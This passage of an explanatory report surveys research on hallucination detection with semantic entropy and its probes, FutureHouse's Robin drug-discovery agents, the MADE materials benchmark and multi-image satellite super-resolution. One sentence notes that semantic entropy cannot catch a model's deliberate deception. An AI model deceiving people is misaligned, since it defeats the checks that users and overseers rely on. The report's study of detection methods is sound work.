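| Short answers, unfamiliar | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.485 |

The paper's largest claimed improvement, 30.1%, is the drop in AED from 0.521 with R-Tuning-U to 0.364 with semantic entropy, shown in the first row. On sentence-length answers, R-Tuning-U did much worse than no training at all, probably because almost every sentence is worded differently. Semantic entropy lowered the AED by only 4% to 10% compared with the original model. The paper also calls the 30.1% a reduction in hallucination rates, but AED counts declined questions as well as wrong answers.

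Even this smaller gain depended on which model grouped the answers. The figures in the table come from using Llama-3-70B-Instruct. With DeBERTa, a much smaller model, the AED for sentence-length answers was 0.411 on familiar questions and 0.432 on unfamiliar ones, both worse than the original model's. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that more training data and less restricted fine-tuning would give better results.

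### Longer answers and cheaper sampling

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that semantic entropy becomes less effective as models give longer one-sentence answers. It ignores how similar the groups of answers are to each other and how much the answers vary within a group. Ten sentences that agree on the main point but each add a different detail could form ten groups, with the same entropy as ten unrelated answers. Their method instead uses the similarity between each pair of answers.

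The other weakness is the amount of computation that sampling requires. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025), three researchers at Spotify reduced the number of sampled answers. Their Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values for the entropy, narrows it with each new answer, and stops when the range is small enough, so clear cases use fewer samples. It matched the detection quality of the *Nature* method with 59% of the samples, or about six answers instead of ten. An SEP still takes far less computation to run, but using the Bayesian method to produce its training labels would reduce the computation needed for training.

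*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) is closer to the semantic entropy probe (SEP) approach. It trains a small second model to predict the whole spread of likely meanings before the main model starts its answer, whereas an SEP predicts only whether semantic entropy is high or low.

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) applies SEPs to models that look up documents before answering. One of its scores estimates how much the model is relying on memory instead of the documents by comparing the probe's reading before and after the layers thought to store learnt facts. Wang reports accuracy 3% to 10% higher than that of ReDeEP, the method SEReDeEP modifies.

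### Answers that are consistently wrong

The most direct outside test of SEPs is *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford's engineering department. It covers four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

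| Question set | Semantic entropy | SEP | Accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

Semantic entropy beat the SEP on every set, as it had in 2024. The accuracy probe beat the SEP on two sets and tied on the third. However, Phillips and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same question set, so they did not test the SEP's main advantage, its performance on unfamiliar questions. They also read the hidden state only before the answer, where SEPs had done slightly worse in the original experiments.

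Their more important finding is that many of Qwen's answers on TriviaQA had a semantic entropy of almost zero. These included both correct answers and hallucinations, so semantic entropy could not separate them. Suppose a model has learnt from bad data that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten. Its entropy is 0, the same as if it had answered "Canberra" every time.

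An SEP has the same problem, because its training target is semantic entropy. A perfect SEP would label the Sydney answer "low", so more training data or a better classifier would not help. The abstention method could make things worse, because the entropy is below the threshold and "Sydney" therefore becomes the training target.

OATML acknowledged in a 2024 blog post that semantic entropy will not catch errors from wrong facts or faulty reasoning learnt in training, or cases of deliberate deception. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) explains the reason formally: the score depends only on the probabilities the model gives to its own possible answers, not on the facts.

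An accuracy probe uses outside information, because someone has checked the answers in its training data. Among Qwen's zero-entropy answers, the probe often gave hallucinations higher risk scores than it gave correct answers, so a hidden state can contain signs of an error that repeated sampling would miss. The probe's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.888, against 0.844 for semantic entropy. It is unclear whether the probe detected something about each answer or had learnt which kinds of question Qwen gets wrong.

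Phillips and colleagues recommend combining the two signals. Adding the accuracy probe clearly helped SEPs, raising AUROC averaged over the four models from 0.745 to 0.82 on TriviaQA and from 0.610 to 0.66 on MedicalQA. The case for adding it to semantic entropy is weaker. Average AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.84 on TriviaQA but fell by about 0.01 to 0.02 on the other two sets. Each test used only about 150 questions per model, so differences this small may be due to chance.

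The failures that matter most in practice may also not show up in AUROC. A hospital might want a system that declines enough questions to keep its error rate below 15%. For Ministral on BioASQ, no threshold on the entropy-based scores achieved this without declining nearly every question, because some of the lowest-entropy answers were wrong. Adding the accuracy probe lowered the error rate. Phillips and colleagues tested only short answers and small models, and caution that larger models may fail differently.

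Razzak has also worked on probes trained on checked facts. He is third author of *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025), with Han, Neil Band, Kossen, Tim Rudner and Gal. Phillips and colleagues group this work with the methods trained on correctness.

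## What has he contributed to AI for science?

Razzak's work on AI for science covers FutureHouse's drug-discovery system Robin, the materials benchmark MADE, and a method for sharpening satellite images. Robin is the best known, but his part in it is unclear. The May 2025 preprint does not list individual contributions. He is tenth of fourteen authors on the version published in *Nature* a year later, *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

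### One cycle of Robin

Robin coordinates three AI agents. Crow writes short reviews of the scientific literature, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses data by writing and running code. A person starts the process by entering the name of a disease. Ghareeb and colleagues chose dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision and has few treatments. One cycle went as follows:

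1. Robin wrote general questions about the disease, and Crow answered them. This stage drew on 151 papers.
2. From the answers, Robin listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a cell test that could screen drugs against it. Its first choice concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that supports the retina. These cells swallow and digest debris, a process called phagocytosis, and Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase it.
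3. After a review of about 400 papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them.
4. The researchers chose drugs from the top of the list and tested them on cells.
5. They uploaded the measurements, and Finch analysed them.
6. Robin used the results to propose a follow-up experiment and a second list of drugs.

To rank the drugs, another language model acted as a judge and compared them two at a time. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, of which it judged 300 chosen at random. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, then gave each drug a strength s, chosen so that the probability of drug i beating drug j,

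P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ),

fitted the judge's decisions as closely as possible. A drug with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four.

On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the human experts' top ten. Some of this agreement arose because the researchers based the judge's instructions on experts' comparisons. When shown the same pair twice, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. These figures don't measure whether the chosen drugs work.

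Besides doing the laboratory work, people carried out the first stage of processing the genetic data. Robin outlines experiments, but a scientist has to turn each outline into a usable protocol. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch depends heavily on instructions from specialists. For the cell test, the specialists explained how to exclude dead and clumped cells and recommended a statistical test. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that people also wrote the paper.

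The first version of Robin could choose which agent to call next, but it almost always called them in the same order. The researchers therefore replaced it with a fixed sequence of steps, which was more stable and easier to use.

### Ripasudil and the cell test

The test used ARPE-19, a lab-grown line of human RPE cells. The researchers gave the cells a drug, waited an hour, and added particles that glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. Three hours later, they measured how brightly individual cells glowed and compared them with cells given only the solvent. Robin had suggested using fragments of the retina's light-sensing cells, which RPE cells clear away in the eye, but the researchers used the particles because those were available.

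In the first round, a compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. The compound blocks ROCK (Rho kinase), an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. In the second round, ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, gave the best result. Doctors in Japan already use ripasudil to treat glaucoma.

Accounts differ on how many drugs the researchers tried. The preprint describes five candidates in the first round, one of them a pair of compounds, and ten in the second. FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives ten for the first round. The preprint's list of materials contains 21 compounds, which would fit ten candidates in each round.

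The size of ripasudil's effect is also uncertain. Finch calculated that it raised phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level in control cells, but a human analysis of the same data put it at 1.75 times. Even the smaller increase is worth following up. The preprint reports both figures but does not explain the gap. The main difference it describes between the two methods is that the human analyst subtracted background glow, but that would normally make the ratio larger, and the background was minimal anyway.

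The researchers tested each ROCK inhibitor at the highest concentration they found for it in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632, so the experiment doesn't show that ripasudil is the stronger drug. Ghareeb and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

Robin had proposed RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, to find out how ROCK inhibition affects the cells. The gene ABCA1 was about three times as active in cells treated with Y-27632 as in untreated cells. It encodes a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells. That could matter because cholesterol-rich deposits under the RPE are an early sign of macular degeneration.

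The preprint's abstract presents this experiment as explaining ripasudil's effect, although the researchers had sequenced only cells treated with Y-27632. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, reports that later sequencing found the same rise with ripasudil, and calls the first ABCA1 result a clue rather than proof of how the treatment works. A more direct test would be to disable ABCA1 and see whether the drugs still increase phagocytosis.

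Both versions of the paper call ABCA1 a "possible novel target", but the gene's link to macular degeneration was already known. A 2021 review, *The Role of the ATP-Binding Cassette A1 (ABCA1) in Human Disease*, describes genetic studies in which variants of the gene affected people's risk of the disease.

The *Nature* version adds tests on primary human RPE stem cells, which come directly from human tissue rather than a long-established cell line. It also reports a second candidate, KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily clock. Rodriques and colleagues say KL001 has not yet been given to people.

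All these results come from cells, not patients. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper, notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Ripasudil has an advantage because its use in glaucoma has already provided safety data. But the cell test cannot show whether enough of the drug would reach the back of the eye, or whether more phagocytosis would save patients' sight.

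### Was the idea new?

Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before. They acknowledge that other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and for other retinal diseases. Tran also points to a 2017 review of ROCK as a drug target in such diseases.

Earlier work had also reported the effect on phagocytosis. When the researchers looked into why Robin had picked Y-27632, they found a paper in its literature search reporting that the compound helped human donor RPE cells that were poor at phagocytosis. The preprint also cites a 2021 paper by Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann on restoring phagocytosis in RPE cells by blocking ROCK. Finnemann later became an author of the *Nature* version.

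Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved, told Tran that "anyone in the field would have known" this was a meaningful hypothesis. He found the tools interesting but considered novelty the main question in judging the system's value. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) described the hypotheses from Robin and a similar Google system as "largely straightforward", each pairing one drug with one disease.

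FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, no other group had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form, and that reaching the idea without its agents would have been very difficult. It accepted that the idea was not a "move 37", a reference to a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. Andrew White, who co-founded FutureHouse and co-wrote the paper, welcomed the comment that the idea was "obvious in retrospect", because it meant people found the idea believable. He said the final test would be whether it helped patients.

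The two sides are partly answering different questions. The specific proposal, ripasudil for the dry form, may well have been new, and Kording did not name anyone who had made it earlier. But the main ideas behind it had already been published, and the preprint describes Robin as combining insights "already present in the scientific literature". Such combinations can still be valuable, and the preprint gives examples of drugs whose second use came ten or more years after the key findings were available. But one disease is too few to show how often Robin's proposals succeed. The researchers had Robin list candidate drugs for ten more diseases, including glaucoma and coeliac disease, but the preprint reports no tests of those candidates.

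### How much did Robin automate?

The preprint and the *Nature* paper both call Robin's approach "semi-autonomous", but they differ on what it automates. The preprint's abstract describes Robin as capable of "fully automating the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". The *Nature* abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), limits this to "hypothesis generation and data analysis for experimental biology". The preprint also says that Robin produced all the "experimental plans" and refers to "a novel treatment", while the *Nature* abstract refers to "experimental directions" and "promising therapeutic candidates".

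The later wording is more accurate, since people chose which drugs to test, changed the material used in the test and told Finch how to analyse the results. FutureHouse's 2025 announcement went further than the preprint and called the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". The 2026 press release says the system is meant to assist researchers rather than replace them. But the *Nature* abstract still describes Robin as the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" new drug candidates, and "validate" is hard to justify because people ran every experiment.

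A broader problem is telling whether such systems are good at research or have only had a few successes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". An AI system can try huge numbers of ideas in mathematics because checking each one costs almost nothing, but each test in biology is slow and expensive, and may settle only part of the question.

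### A benchmark for finding materials

MADE (short for MAterials Discovery Environments) allows researchers to compare whole discovery systems, because a computer performs the tests. An AI agent or a simpler algorithm proposes a material, receives its calculated energy, and uses the result to choose the next proposal, up to a fixed number of tests. Earlier benchmarks mostly set separate tasks, such as predicting a property of each material on a list, so they could not measure how well a system learns from its own results. Gal, Calvo Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *OATML at ICML 2026*, list MADE among the group's papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Razzak is the fourth of MADE's seven authors.

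The aim is to find stable compounds. The feedback is the formation energy, the compound's energy compared with that of its pure elements. A negative value means that forming the compound releases energy, but the compound may still be unstable, because the same atoms might have even less energy in another combination.

Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom. A system proposes A₃B, whose formation energy is −0.4. The same four atoms could form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of (2 × −1.0 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = −0.5. Because −0.5 is lower than −0.4, A₃B would tend to break up into AB and A. If its energy were −0.6, it would be stable.

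Repeating this comparison for every mixture of A and B gives a boundary called the convex hull, which marks the lowest energy that known materials can reach at each composition. A new compound below the hull is stable. One slightly above it may be metastable, meaning it can last a long time even though a lower-energy arrangement exists. Diamond, which has slightly more energy than graphite, is an example.

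Malik and colleagues score a method by how quickly it finds new materials compared with a baseline search. For example, if the baseline found two stable compounds in 50 tests and the method found eight, the method would be four times as fast. The aim is to find many different compounds rather than the single best one, so a method has to keep exploring after its first success.

Users can build a system from interchangeable parts. For example, one part might generate crystal structures, another filter out the unpromising ones, and a third select which to test. Users can then change one part and rerun the search to see how much that part contributes. Robin's case study doesn't include this kind of comparison, so it cannot show whether the literature search, the ranking or the researchers' choices mattered most.

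Testing compounds by calculation also limits what a good score means. A compound that is stable in a calculation may be impossible to make or have no useful properties. MADE therefore measures how efficiently a system searches, and researchers still have to find out in a laboratory whether the materials are useful.

### Sharper images from free satellites

Razzak's first-author paper on satellite images also deals with expensive data. Satellite images detailed enough to show individual buildings usually cost money. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places repeatedly and their images are free, but each pixel in the sharpest images covers a 10-metre square, about the size of a house.

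Super-resolution produces a sharper image from one or more blurry ones. With only one image, a model has to fill in the missing detail from patterns it has learnt. Razzak and colleagues used several images of each place, which can contain extra information because their pixels rarely line up exactly.

For example, a row of 10-metre pixels might cross dark ground and then a bright roof that starts 15 metres along. If the ground has a brightness of 0 and the roof 8, the first three pixels read 0, 4 and 8. The second pixel could be half roof or entirely something grey. In a second image, shifted by 5 metres, the pixels covering 5 to 15 metres and 15 to 25 metres read 0 and 8. Together, the two images show that the roof starts at 15 metres.

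The researchers trained the model on repeated Sentinel-2 images paired with sharper images of the same places from PlanetScope, a commercial satellite service. The sharper images came from SpaceNet 7, a public machine learning competition. According to the paper, this was the first use of multi-image super-resolution on multi-spectral satellite images, which record several bands of light, including some invisible ones.

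PlanetScope's sensors respond to light differently from Sentinel-2's, so a model trained only to make Sentinel-2 images match PlanetScope's could learn PlanetScope's colours along with its detail. The resulting images could look sharper but be less useful to scientists, who use Sentinel-2's very precise measurements of brightness in each band to study things such as vegetation. Razzak and colleagues added a radiometric consistency module to preserve that precision.

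The method did better than single-image super-resolution and other baselines on several measures of image quality. An image can look right and score well on those measures without being more useful, so the researchers also tested how well a computer could outline buildings in the results. Using several images gave better outlines than using one. According to the paper, this was the first assessment of whether multi-image super-resolution helps with that task.

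One drawback of combining images from different dates is that a building may go up or come down between them. That may be acceptable for mapping towns where nobody can pay for detailed images. A later paper, *High-Resolution Building and Road Detection from Sentinel-2* (2023), also uses the free images to find buildings, and it finds roads too.
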